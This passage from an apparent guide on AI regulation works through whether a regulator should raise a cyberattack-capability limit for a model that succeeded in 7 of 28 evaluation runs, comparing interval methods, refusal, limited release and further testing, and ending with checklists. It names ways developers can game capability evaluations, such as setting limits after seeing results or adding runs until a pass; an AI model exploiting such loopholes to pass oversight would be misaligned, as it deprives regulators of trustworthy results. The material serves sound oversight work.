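Pooling also favours the developer, which proposed the 40 percent limit because of its own 14 runs. Only the evaluator's runs test that limit independently, and on those the model misses it by 21 points. But 14 runs are a harsh test, because a model with a true rate of 25 percent would miss the limit in 72 percent of such tests. The regulator should decide before the evaluator starts whether to pool the runs or use only the evaluator's, although in this case the model fails either way.

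Dropping the disputed run affects the result by lowering the pooled bound to 39.2 percent. The choice of formula also matters. For seven successes in 28, the textbook approximation gives 38.5 percent, which would pass. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method used here too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. These give 40.2 and 40.6 percent, so the model still narrowly fails.

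### Three possible decisions

The regulator could refuse:

The regulator refuses to raise the limit to 40 percent. The model succeeded in 7 of 28 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 41.9 percent. The developer chose the new limit after seeing its own result and has not shown that at most one in twenty serious attackers would get past its safeguards. The developer may apply again when it has that evidence.

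An assessor who began by treating all success rates as equally plausible would now estimate a 79 percent chance that the model's rate is over the original limit and a 6 percent chance that it is over 40 percent. The decision therefore depends much more on whether 40 percent is an acceptable limit than on another point or two in the model's score, and the developer has given little evidence that 40 percent is acceptable. If the safeguards work as well as the developer believes, a refusal would make customers wait for a model that was already safe enough.

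The regulator could also approve a limited release:

> The developer may supply the model to 200 vetted organisations for 90 days, with all safeguards on. It must suspend access within 24 hours if anyone bypasses the safeguards. The approval ends on day 90 unless, by then, the evaluator has recorded at most 17 successes in 60 new runs and 59 independent attempts to bypass the safeguards have all failed. If it ends, the developer must withdraw the model until the model meets the 20 percent limit.

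The model is probably below 40 percent, and AISI's undefended network was an easier target than many real ones, partly because a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Vetted customers are also less likely to attack anyone, and some may use the model to find flaws in their own systems. But suspending access does not stop someone from using a stolen copy. By day 90 the customers may depend on the model, which would pressure the regulator to extend the approval.

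Its third option is to ask for more runs:

The regulator will decide after the evaluator completes 60 new runs on the same version of the model, with the same tools and budget. It will not count the earlier 28 runs. If the new runs include 17 or fewer successes, it will accept that the success rate is below 40 percent.

This is appropriate when one disputed run can reverse the result. A model with a true rate of 25 percent would pass slightly more than three-quarters of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 40 percent would pass about 4 percent of the time. The evaluator might need up to six billion tokens.

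Adding 14 runs to the existing 28 would take less testing, but it would give a model at exactly 40 percent a second chance, raising its probability of passing from 3.1 to 5.8 percent. One planned extension like this does little harm. But if the developer may keep adding runs until the model passes, even such a model will pass eventually.

Refusal is the best decision on this evidence. More runs would measure the model precisely against a limit that nobody has justified, and they can't show whether the safeguards work. If the developer had already proved that at most one attacker in twenty gets past the safeguards, the regulator should ask for the 60 runs instead. The limited release makes sense mainly if waiting would do harm, for example because attackers already have a similar model and defenders need this one to find flaws first.

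### A checklist

For the person who revises the threshold:

| What to do | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Write down what anyone has learned since the old limit | The only reasons are a launch date or a competitor |
| Derive the new limit from the acceptable risk | It is the lowest round number that the latest result passes |
| Plan enough runs for a safe system to pass most of the time | A single success decides the outcome |
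| Fix the version, budget, scoring and number of runs beforehand | Nobody can explain why testing stopped when it did |
| Look for faults in welcome and unwelcome results alike | Every discarded run was unwelcome |
| Report the result under the old rule and the new one | The old result is missing |

For the person who judges the revision:

| What to do | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Check who has to prove what, before and after the change | The applicant now offers "no evidence of danger" as proof of safety |
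| Recalculate the bound from the raw counts | The result passes under one formula and fails under the others |
| Repeat the calculation without each disputed choice | The applicant needs all of them to pass |
| Get fresh measurements from someone the applicant doesn't control | The evaluator had less time or a smaller budget than the applicant |
| Compare the test with real use | Every run took place on the same network |
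| Test compensating safeguards separately | They were already on when the applicant tested the model |
| Set an expiry date and name the result that ends the approval | The date passes and the system stays in use on the same terms |
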